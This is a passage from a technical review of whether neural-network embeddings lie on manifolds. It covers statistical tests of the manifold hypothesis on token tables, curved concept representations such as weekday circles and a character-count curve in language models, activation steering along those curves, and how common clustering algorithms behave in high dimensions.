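Fefferman and colleagues built both bounds into a test. After scaling the data to fit in a ball of radius 1, their algorithm looks for a manifold of dimension *d* that meets the limits on volume (*V*), reach (τ) and average squared error (ε). It arranges short cylinders end to end and side by side, as if each lay flat along a piece of the unknown surface. Inside each cylinder it finds the gently curved sheet that best fits the data, then blends the sheets into one manifold. It repeats this for a huge number of cylinder arrangements and rejects the hypothesis if none gives a good enough fit.

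The answer is only approximate, by a factor *C*:

- A positive answer means that a manifold exists with volume at most *CV*, reach at least τ/*C* and error at most *C*ε.
- A negative answer means that no manifold exists with volume at most *V*/*C*, reach at least *C*τ and error at most ε/*C*.

At least one of these statements is always true, and for intermediate data both are. The constant *C* depends only on *d*, and Fefferman and colleagues give no value for it. Suppose *C* were 10 and a researcher asked for a volume of 100, a reach of 0.05 and an error of 0.01. A positive answer would guarantee only a reach of 0.005 and an average squared distance of 0.1, or a typical distance of about a third of the ball's radius. A negative answer would exclude only manifolds that bend very little, with a reach of at least 0.5.

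The number of samples needed does not depend on the ambient dimension, which is the main theoretical achievement. Up to an unstated constant, it is

*n* = [*N* ln⁴(*N*/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε², where *N* = *V* [1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(*d*/2)]

and δ is the allowed chance of a wrong answer. For a two-dimensional surface with *V* = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, *N* is 1,100 and *n* is about 200 billion. The number of arithmetic operations is exp(*C*(*V*/τᵈ) *n* ln(1/τ)). Even with *C* = 1, that is a number with about 20 trillion digits. These are worst-case figures, but they explain why no one could run the test as specified on a token table.

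Choosing τ is also difficult because the reach of real data is hard to measure. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses a standard formula that, for each pair of points *p* and *q*, divides the squared distance between them by 2*h*, where *h* is the distance from *q* to the manifold's tangent space at *p*. The reach is the smallest value over all pairs. On a circle every pair gives the radius, but on an irregular surface a single pair can determine the reach, and a sample may easily miss that pair.

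According to theory that Koulakis and Seibold review, the error in the estimated inverse of the reach, given *n* points on a *d*-dimensional manifold, shrinks as *n*^(−1/*d*) when two nearly touching parts of the manifold determine the reach. When a sharp bend determines it, the guaranteed rate is only *n*^(−2/(3*d*−1)). Halving the error on a ten-dimensional manifold would thus take about 1,000 times as many points in the first case and up to 23,000 times as many in the second. Koulakis and Seibold avoid this problem by generating images on dense grids, for example of a heart that moves, turns and changes size. This lets them calculate the reach accurately, but only for manifolds of up to four dimensions.

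### Counting tokens in a growing ball

Robinson and colleagues do not search for a surface at all. They look for individual tokens around which no surface of moderate reach would produce the observed pattern of neighbours. For each token in the table, the procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the distance from the token to every other token.
2. Count the tokens within distance *r*, written *N*(*r*), as *r* grows.
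3. Plot log *N*(*r*) against log *r*. On a manifold of dimension *d*, the plot is a straight line with slope *d*.
4. Estimate the slope at each radius from three successive points on the plot, and look for abrupt changes.
5. Reject the manifold hypothesis at that token if the slope changes significantly at a radius below the assumed reach.

Suppose 10 tokens lie within distance 1 of a certain token, 80 within distance 2 and 2,560 within distance 4. The first doubling of distance multiplies the count by 2³ and the second by 2⁵, so the slope rises from 3 to 5. In a flat patch of fixed dimension, the slope would stay constant. TwoNN averages over all the tokens, so it would not reveal a single neighbourhood like this one. The whole procedure took about 12 hours per model on one desktop processor, nearly all of it spent computing distances.

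Some changes of slope are harmless. In a long, thin strip, for example, the slope falls from 2 to about 1 once the ball is wider than the strip. Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a weaker hypothesis, that the tokens lie on a fibre bundle. A fibre bundle is a base surface with a copy of the same small shape, the fibre, attached at every point. In the strip, the base is the long direction and the fibre is the short one. The slope for small balls reflects the dimensions of the base and the fibre added together, and the slope for larger balls reflects mainly the base. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as the radius grows, but it cannot rise.

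A rising slope also rejects this weaker hypothesis. It can occur where a thread joins a sheet. A small ball centred on the thread contains only thread, so the slope is 1, but a larger ball also includes part of the sheet, so the slope rises.

### Results for four token tables

Robinson and colleagues tested GPT2, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics. They used a significance level of 0.001 and reported correcting for the number of tokens tested. The figures below come from the May 2025 version of the paper.

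| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fibre-bundle rejections | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for at least one token in every model. If even one token is truly singular, meaning that the set does not look flat around it, the hypothesis is false for the whole embedding table. But the test rejected the hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand, and it did not reject the fibre-bundle hypothesis for any token in Pythia-6.9B.

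The spread of the dimension estimates is a separate argument against a single manifold. At small radii, the middle half of the estimates runs from 20 to 531 for GPT2 and from 9 to 220 for Mistral-7B. On their conference poster, Robinson and colleagues show that GPT2's estimates fall into several peaks, including one for numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions, and another mostly for fragments of words. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used their own measure of local dimension and also found a range of values. Tokens with low values often belonged to clusters with a common meaning, unlike tokens with high values.

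The highest estimates of dimension deserve little trust. At a slope of 389, the count goes from 10 tokens to 1,000 while the radius grows by 1.2 per cent, so the estimate depends on a thin shell of tokens at almost the same distance. At Llemma-7B's slope of 4,096, the count would go from one token to the entire vocabulary while the radius grew by 0.25 per cent. That slope equals the ambient dimension and looks like a ceiling on the estimate. Even if groups of tokens did differ in dimension, the embeddings could still form a union of manifolds.

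### What a rejection rules out

A rejection counts only if the slope changes at a radius below the reach, because beyond that distance an ordinary manifold can curve back on itself and bring in extra tokens. Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their choice, the test can reject a genuine manifold. They acknowledge this, but note that any manifold fitting the data would then have to curve sharply. Because of the theorem on finite distances, no test could support a more general conclusion. In their poster, they accordingly claim only that the embeddings are not samples from a "low curvature manifold". They called the token space "provably" not a fibre bundle in an early version of the paper, but in the published abstract they write that "the evidence suggests" it is not one.

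Uneven density can also produce a rising slope without any singularity. Suppose tokens are scattered over a flat plane, one per unit of area, with an extra clump of 100 tokens centred 5 units from the token under test. About 50 tokens then lie within distance 4 and about 213 within distance 6, which gives a slope of 3.6 even though the surface has dimension 2. The theorem behind the test assumes that the tokens are sampled at random from a smooth density on the surface. Token tables may well contain clumps, for example of numbers or names, so some rejections may reflect clumping.

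The reported numbers of rejections are close to what chance would produce without a correction for multiple tests. At a significance level of 0.001, GPT2 has 68 rejections where about 50 would be expected by chance, Llemma-7B has 33 against 32, Mistral-7B has 40 against 32, and Pythia-6.9B has 54 against 50. If the correction worked as Robinson and colleagues describe, chance should produce almost no rejections and the resemblance is a coincidence, but it is close enough to justify an independent rerun. A few tokens would stand out either way. The smallest p-value in GPT2 is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, while the smallest of 50,000 produced by chance would typically be about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

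Robinson and colleagues suggest that singular points may reflect words with several meanings or grammatical roles. The tokens that fail the fibre-bundle test include "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder", which forms "launder", as in clothes or money. These examples are suggestive, but many English words have more than one role, and the paper does not check whether they are less common among the tokens that passed. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical vocabularies, yet no English word appears on both models' lists of manifold rejections. If ambiguity in the language were the main cause, the lists should overlap. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training, but chance rejections would also differ from model to model. Lee et al., by contrast, found that the local geometry of each token is similar across language models.

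A token that passes the test may still be singular. At the crossing of a figure of eight, the number of points within any small radius is about twice what a single curve would give. The log-log slope is still 1, so the test does not reject the crossing, even though the figure is not a manifold there. The 50,189 GPT2 tokens that were not rejected are therefore no evidence that most of the embedding table is smooth.

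Robinson and colleagues also tested only token embedding tables. Researchers could apply the same counting procedure to hidden activations or an image encoder's output, where they can collect as many points as they like. For the later stages of a language model, the paper offers only a theorem on whether irregularities in the table survive to the output.

### Do irregular tokens make a model unstable?

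Robinson and colleagues predict that when two prompts mean the same thing and only one contains an irregular token, the response to the one with the irregular token will probably be less stable. Their main support for this is a theorem. Suppose a model reads *w* tokens at a time, each a vector of ℓ numbers, and the token vectors lie in a manifold of dimension *d*. A full input then has up to *wd* degrees of freedom, and the output vectors for *m* tokens have *m*ℓ coordinates in total. When *m*ℓ is more than twice *wd*, and *m* is no greater than *w*, the output of a typical transformer contains a faithful copy of the input space, including any singular points.

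GPT2 reads up to 1,024 tokens of 768 numbers each. With the large-radius median of 14 as *d*, 38 output tokens are enough. With the small-radius median of 389, the theorem requires 1,038, which is more than the 1,024 allowed. Together, the two conditions require *d* to be less than half of ℓ, or 384 for GPT2, so GPT2 narrowly fails at small radii. The input length cancels out, which is why the poster lists longer context windows among the things that would not remove the instability. Llemma-7B also passes only at large radii, while Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B pass at both.

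Using the median for *d* is questionable, because a manifold that contains every token must have at least the largest local dimension. However, three-quarters of the small-radius estimates for Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B are at most 220 and 235 respectively, far below the limit of 2,048. The theorem also applies only to transformers that are typical in a mathematical sense, and training might produce one that is not.

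The larger gap in the argument is that a faithful copy of the input space preserves singular points, such as crossings or changes of dimension, but this does not imply an unstable response, in which nearby inputs produce distant outputs. As long as the activations stay within a bounded region, the layers limit how far a small change in the input can move the output, whether or not the token is irregular. People also change prompts by replacing whole tokens, which usually moves the input much farther than the tiny distances at which singularity is defined.

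Comparing responses to paraphrased prompts with and without irregular tokens, matched for word frequency, could settle the matter. Robinson and colleagues leave such experiments to future work. On their poster, they suggest that irregular tokens may explain glitch tokens, which trigger strange responses from a model, but their lists of rejected tokens consist largely of ordinary words and fragments.

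## Curved structures found for single concepts in language models

The tests so far treated all of a network's embeddings as one set. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a language model's hidden activations trace a curve or a surface when one concept varies and everything else stays fixed or averages out. Researchers call this shape a concept manifold. The concept can be a day of the week, a year, a colour or the number of characters so far on a line of text.

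### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such shapes and found days and months arranged in order around circles. They started from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them. A circle needs two dimensions, and an autoencoder with only two directions for it would have to use both for nearly every input. Training penalises the number of directions in use, so the autoencoder tends to learn many directions in the circle's plane, each for a short arc. Many of these directions have high cosine similarity, so a clustering algorithm can pick them out. The search had three steps:

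1. Cluster the dictionary directions by cosine similarity. GPT-2's dictionary gave 1,000 clusters.
2. For each cluster, rebuild the activations from that cluster's directions alone.
3. Project the result onto pairs of principal components and test whether the pattern needs both dimensions.

The test used two scores. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other, over all rotations of the axes. It is near zero when the plane combines two unrelated concepts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, and it is high when the plane holds two concepts that never occur together. A circle has a high separability index because each coordinate restricts the other at every rotation, and a low mixture index because no narrow band holds most of the points. On a combination of the two scores, the days ranked 9th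 of the 1,000 clusters, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. When the scores were combined another way, the months ranked 105th. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

In this work, clustering grouped learned directions, not embeddings, and was used only to suggest where to look. The evidence for circles came from the projections and the two scores. Clustering can also miss real shapes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, took the three directions most relevant to each of colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity did not group the directions by concept, but two measures of which directions were active together did.

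Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right. The researchers replaced the activation at the day's token with its average over all prompts, but set its position on the circle to that of a different day. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

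### The character-count curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) traced one concept manifold in much more detail in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up token lengths, compare the total with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

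The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They searched a dictionary of 10 million learned features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, for ones whose activity depended on the character count. The activity of ten features rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. For example, one was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. At most counts two features were active at once, which suggested that the ten features marked successive stretches of one continuous curve.

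Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations at each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages to see the curve without relying on the features. Six directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix, with an intrinsic dimension of 1.

That figure is partly built into the method, since the researchers computed one average for each value of one number. The more informative findings are that successive counts lie next to each other on a smooth path and that the path needs far fewer directions than the 149 that 150 unrelated points could need. Individual activations scatter around the path, and probes trained to read the count from them had a typical error of about 5 characters.

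A linear probe (a straight-line readout) after layer 1 also predicted the count well, with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The counts can still lie on a curve, just as height gives a person's position on a spiral staircase even though the staircase winds.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the bending as a compromise. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to stand out from the noise, so the vector for count 150 would have to be extremely long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve through a few dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and still separates them.

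A simplified model on a circle shows what squeezing the curve into few dimensions does to it. Suppose each point should be similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. Symmetry makes the best five directions a constant, cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t* and sin 2*t*. If all five have equal weight, the cosine similarity of two points an angle Δ apart is

(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5.

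This is 1 for identical points and falls to 0 at 72 degrees, as intended. It drops to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. The researchers found the same rise and fall in the similarities between Haiku's averages and call it ringing.

The extra dimensions also help the model compare the count with the line width. Some attention heads, the components that compare a token with earlier ones, rotate the count curve relative to a similar curve for line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This raises the highest cosine similarity between the two curves from about 0.25 to nearly 1, so the head responds strongly when a line is almost full. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking where they match. The model uses several heads with different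 offsets because one alone gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left.

Two interventions support this account. Deleting the count subspace from an early layer did much more damage than deleting a random subspace of the same size, but only where the next token was a line break. In the second, the researchers took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they made the change only within the six directions.

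### Steering along the curves

Bhalla and colleagues looked for similar curves in many concepts. They wrote prompts from templates in which little changed except one value, such as an age, a temperature, a day or a colour. PCA of the layer-19 activations in Llama 3.1 8B showed smooth curves for several concepts and, for colours, a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. They then steered the model, changing its activations as it ran. As they moved the activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the output probabilities also changed smoothly. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", since no one has shown that the shapes meet the strict definition.

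Steering between neighbouring values cannot show that the curve matters, because a straight line between them stays close to it. With seven days evenly spaced around a circle, the line from Wednesday to Thursday stays within a tenth of a radius of the arc, but the line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a curve through the averages. They then compared the curve with the straight line by replacing the activation with 50 successive points along each.

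Steering along the curve moved the most probable answer from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Steering along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. The researchers also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities without intervention, and measured how far steering took the outputs from that curve. The table gives the total departure along each path. It also gives the correlation between distances in activation space, measured along the activation curve or in a straight line, and distances between the corresponding outputs.

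| Concept | Departure, curve | Departure, straight line | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, using an optimiser to find activations that would produce a normal sequence of outputs. The resulting paths matched the fitted curve with an *R*² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the *R*² was 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

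A numerical task gave a similar result. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers. The model inferred their mean and spread and predicted further numbers to match. The researchers tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. Steering in a straight line made the spread much too large, while steering along the curve kept it close to 100.

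The researchers in those experiments closely controlled the prompts. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* instead uses the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, whose activations in Llama 2 7B mix the date with everything else about the work. Its probe searches for every smooth function of the release year that can be predicted linearly from the activations. At layer 16, it found five functions that roughly separate the decades. Their *R*² on works the probe had not seen was 0.34 to 0.44, so an activation gives only a rough position on the time curve.

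Steering 1,400 of these works towards each year from 1950 to 2020, at every layer in turn, made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the target. The effect was strongest at layers 8 and 14, dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, perhaps because by then the model had copied the date to the token where it writes its answer.

### Whether models use the shapes

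A visible concept manifold is weak evidence that a model uses it. If a program only stored photographs of a clock face, the images would form a closed loop, because photographs taken a minute apart are nearly identical, but the program would never work out the time. The loop would also remain in many lower-dimensional projections of the images. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, projecting a finite set of points onto enough randomly chosen directions roughly preserves all the distances between them, and the number of directions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Similar inputs tend to have similar activations, so orderly shapes should appear whether or not later layers use them.

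GPT-2 represents the days of the week and the months in circles, but it solved only 8 of Engels and colleagues' 49 weekday problems and 10 of their 144 month problems.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle of months. To answer "what month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The circle is visible at the token for the input month in every layer. At the final token, where the model combines the two numbers, the sum forms at layer 18, but a circle of months appears only at layers 22 to 25.

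Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by transferring activations between prompts. Inserting activations from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February. Inserting activations from the months question into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114, but never the name of a month. The addition uses circular patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as for ordinary numbers, rather than 12. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' intervention in similar models, because a model can use the position on the circle to identify the month named in the question without rotating around the circle to find the answer.

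Steering is the main reply to the objection that later layers may ignore these curves. If they did, moving an activation along a curve would have no orderly effect, and moving it along a straight path would work at least as well. The strength of this reply depends on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, so close to the output that the activation mostly encodes the answer itself. Gupta and colleagues steered the same model around the weekday ring at layer 2. The output changed in seven steps, barely changing near each day and changing rapidly between days.

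Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the arcs between days encode anything. Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift with clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while steering by the same amount in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring and did not fill the arcs.

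This evidence for seven discrete states instead of a continuous ring is not conclusive, because the tokens for the days' names account for much of the step pattern and days are already discrete. Ages, colours and character counts may behave differently. The evidence that a model uses the shape itself is strongest for the counting curve, because Gurnee and colleagues intervened in early layers and identified the attention heads that rotate the curve.

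### Why many curves do not make a low-dimensional space

Even if every concept had its own perfect curve, the activations as a whole could still have a high dimension. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* describes an activation as a sum,

*x* = φ₁(*z*₁) + φ₂(*z*₂) + … + φₘ(*z*ₘ) + η,

where *z*ᵢ is the value of concept *i*, φᵢ gives the matching point on that concept's manifold, and η is everything else.

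Gupta and colleagues' study offers some support for this picture. In web text, activations for the same weekday were scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. The researchers put each of the seven days into the same passage and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, so the preceding text mostly adds the same shift to every day.

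Now suppose that there are *m* concepts, each a circle of radius 1 in its own plane, with the planes at right angles and η equal to zero. The activation is

(cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂, …, cos θₘ, sin θₘ).

Locating a point takes all *m* angles, so the intrinsic dimension is *m*. If the angles vary independently and evenly, the variance is spread equally over all 2*m* coordinates, as in the 20-coordinate loop, so the linear dimension is 2*m*. With 100 such concepts, the intrinsic dimension is 100 and the linear dimension is 200, although each concept is one-dimensional. If each curve instead spanned six directions, as the counting curve roughly does, the linear dimension would be about 600.

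The 100 circles together form a smooth manifold, but it could not be detected from neighbour distances, for the same reason as in the 50-dimensional ball. Among 10,000 random points, a point's nearest neighbour would be about 12 away, while two random points are typically about 14 apart.

Real activations may have still more dimensions. Engels and colleagues found that their circles are closer to cones, because the strength of the concept varies as well as its position on the circle. Strength adds a second dimension for each concept, so 100 active concepts would give 200 intrinsic dimensions.

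The sum is a simplification, and Bhalla and colleagues, who use the same model, do not claim that networks follow it exactly. Sarfati and colleagues found that adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread does not reproduce the surface that the activations trace when both vary. But two quantities that vary independently and affect the activations in distinct ways still give a surface with two intrinsic dimensions, even if that surface is not the sum of two curves.

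The number of concepts active at once also varies. If one sentence involves 20 one-dimensional concepts and another involves 100, their activations lie on pieces of dimension 20 and 100. If a concept's strength can shrink to zero, the pieces meet there, so the whole set is not a single smooth manifold. The local claim can still hold, with a dimension set by the number of active concepts. No one has counted active concepts directly. Bhalla and colleagues recovered at least 85 per cent of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's activations using autoencoders with 64 to 256 directions active at a time, but several of those directions may belong to one concept, so these figures are only a rough guide.

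## How clusters are found and scored

A clustering algorithm divides a set of points into groups without using labels. Its output bears directly on only one of the four claims, the grouping claim, and is weak evidence even there, because each algorithm assumes groups of a certain shape and will usually produce them whether or not the data contain them. Lowe and colleagues ran five algorithms on image embeddings, including the four described here.

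### k-means

The user of k-means chooses the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. The aim is to find the *k* groups with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centre (the mean) of their own group. The standard procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, starts from *k* centres and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of its points.

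The total squared distance never rises, but the algorithm can stop at a poor clustering. For example, four points could lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high. The best two clusters are the left pair and the right pair, with a total of 1. If the starting centres are the midpoints of the two long sides, the algorithm groups the top pair and the bottom pair. Each point is 2 from its own centre and about 2.24 from the other, so no point changes cluster and the total stays at 16. Researchers therefore try several starts, or use k-means++, which tends to place the starting centres far apart. Lowe and colleagues used k-means++ with one start per clustering.

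In k-means, the boundary between two clusters is flat and halfway between their centres. This suits compact, round groups of similar width, but no choice of two centres can separate a ring from a larger ring around it.

Lloyd's algorithm can also fail on round groups, as Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) show in *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*. Each point pulls the centre of its own cluster towards itself because it is included in the mean. Suppose the centres of two true groups vary with variance 1 in each coordinate, and the points scatter around them with variance σ². The points are sorted into two clusters of 10, with one point in the wrong cluster. Per coordinate, that point's average squared distance is 0.9σ² + 1.62 to the centre of the wrong cluster and 1.1σ² to the centre of the right one. If σ² is above 8.1, the wrong centre is nearer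 on average, and with enough coordinates it is almost certainly nearer. Lederman and colleagues prove that nearly every division of the points is then stable, so the algorithm returns the division it started with.

Hartigan's algorithm, a 1975 variant, avoids this by moving one point at a time and rescaling the squared distances. In the example, it multiplies the distance to the point's own centre by 10/9 and the distance to the other centre by 10/11. Both noise terms become σ² and cancel in the comparison, leaving 1.8 for the point's own centre and 0 for the other, so the point moves to the right cluster. Lederman and colleagues tested both algorithms on 200 posts from two newsgroups, with 5,000 coordinates per post, and kept the best of 500 starts for each. Lloyd's algorithm scored 0.27 and Hartigan's 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true groups.

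The noise needed for complete failure grows roughly in proportion to the number of points per cluster. Such failure is therefore more plausible for iNaturalist, where Lowe and colleagues had 10 photographs per species, than for CIFAR-10, where they had 1,000 per class.

### Agglomerative clustering with Ward linkage

Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until only one is left. The result is a tree, which the user cuts at a chosen number of clusters or a chosen distance. The linkage is the rule for picking the next merge. Ward linkage picks the pair whose merger adds least to the k-means total. For clusters *A* and *B* with |*A*| and |*B*| points, the increase is

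|*A*| |*B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|) × (distance between their centres)².

Ward linkage starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that least increase the total squared distance from points to their cluster centres. Merging two single points 2 apart adds 2 to this total, while merging two clusters of 50 whose centres are 1 apart adds 25, so Ward linkage merges the single points first. It tends to produce compact clusters of similar size. It needs no starting centres, but it cannot undo a merge.

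Ties between distances are another weakness. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that any method restricted to merging two clusters at a time must sometimes give results that depend on the order in which the points are listed. For example, if three points are all the same distance apart, the data don't determine which two should merge first.

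### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering replaces distances with a nearest-neighbour graph. It then looks for ways to give each point *i* a number *f*ᵢ so that linked points get similar numbers, measuring the mismatch as the sum of (*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)² over all links. If the graph consists of two unconnected pieces, giving 1 to every point in one piece and 0 to the rest makes the mismatch zero, and these numbers identify the two groups exactly.

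The mismatch equals *f*ᵀ*Lf*, where *L* is the graph Laplacian, a matrix with each point's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. The eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues are the sets of numbers that vary least between linked points. The algorithm takes about as many eigenvectors as the desired number of clusters, uses each point's entries in them as its new coordinates, and clusters the points by these coordinates with k-means or a similar method.

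Spectral clustering assumes that a group is a set of points joined by many short links, with few links to other groups. The group can have any shape, so the method can find two separate rings. In *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, von Luxburg (2007) writes that it very often outperforms k-means. It can go wrong when stray points form bridges between groups, or when the graph has so few links that a real group breaks apart. Lowe and colleagues found that 10 to 50 neighbours worked best and that the exact number mattered little. They gave spectral clustering unreduced or PCA-reduced embeddings, because it already reduces dimensions using a graph like UMAP's.

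### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions surrounded by sparser ones. It does not need the number of clusters and can leave points unassigned. It works as follows:

1. Find each point's core distance, the distance to its *m*-th nearest neighbour. A small core distance means a dense neighbourhood.
2. Define the separation of two points as the largest of three numbers: their two core distances and the distance between them. This pushes isolated points away from everything else.
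3. Link all pairs whose separation is below a threshold, then lower the threshold gradually so that the linked groups break up.
4. Ignore fragments smaller than a minimum size, and keep the groups that last over the widest range of densities.

Points outside the selected groups go into a noise class. The groups can have any shape, but the algorithm needs a clear drop in density between them. Lowe and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at 5 for most datasets. They also capped clusters at 20 per cent of the data, because HDBSCAN found very few clusters for some encoders. HDBSCAN often put half the images into the noise class, which they scored as one more cluster. This lowered its results, but ignoring those images would have scored it only on the easier ones.

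### Why distances become nearly equal

The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the terms average 2, so the typical distance in *D* dimensions is about √(2*D*), while its standard deviation stays near 1. Two random points are roughly 2.3 apart in 3 dimensions, 24.5 apart in 300 and 39.2 apart in 768. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* explains that as *D* grows, the gap between the nearest and farthest points becomes small relative to the distances but need not shrink to zero.

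Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that the ratio of the farthest to the nearest distance tends to 1 if the relative variance of the distances (their variance divided by the square of their mean) falls to zero as dimensions are added. In their experiments, the effect appeared with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, combine this result with a 2009 theorem by Robert Durrant and Ata Kabán, which shows that near and far points remain distinguishable by distance if the relative variance does not fall to zero and there are enough points.

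A large number of coordinates does not by itself make distances nearly equal. Beyer and colleagues note that points on a straight line keep the contrast between near and far distances however many coordinates they have. For a Gaussian cloud, the relative variance of the squared distances is 2/γ, where γ is the participation ratio, so distances are nearly equal only if the variance is spread over many directions.

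Two clusters can be clearly separate even when distances between points are nearly the same within and across them. For example, in two round clusters of 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, with variance 1 in every coordinate and centres 5 apart, points are typically 39.2 apart within a cluster and 39.5 apart across clusters. About a quarter of a point's ten nearest neighbours come from the other cluster. But assigning every point to the nearer of the two true centres would misplace only 0.6 per cent of them, because a centre is an average and has little noise.

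HDBSCAN is affected most by this, because any threshold loose enough to link most of a cluster also links points across the gap. Ward linkage makes its first merges between single points and cannot undo mistaken ones. Spectral clustering starts from a graph with many wrong links, but its eigenvectors depend on the whole pattern of links and can tolerate some errors. Averaging protects k-means, provided it starts near the right centres. *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (Amate, Lounissi and colleagues, 2026) reviews literature that fits this ranking: density-based methods gained most from non-linear reduction, and partitioning and hierarchical methods gained less.

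Distance concentration is milder in real embeddings and varies between models. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, measured distances between last-token activations for short passages in five language models. In Pythia, all distances between passages from books were above 15 and only two were below 20, although the distances varied more than they would in a Gaussian cloud. They also measured distances within the unembedding table, which holds one vector per token and is used to score possible next tokens. These distances were concentrated in Pythia and OPT but not in OLMo, Mistral or Llama. Some passages were hubs, meaning that they were among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. The hubs were not similar in meaning to the passages around them, so a nearest-neighbour graph would link passages that differ in meaning.

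### Scoring clusters against labels

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) compares clusters *V* with given labels *U*:

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (mean of *H*(*U*) and *H*(*V*) − E[MI]).

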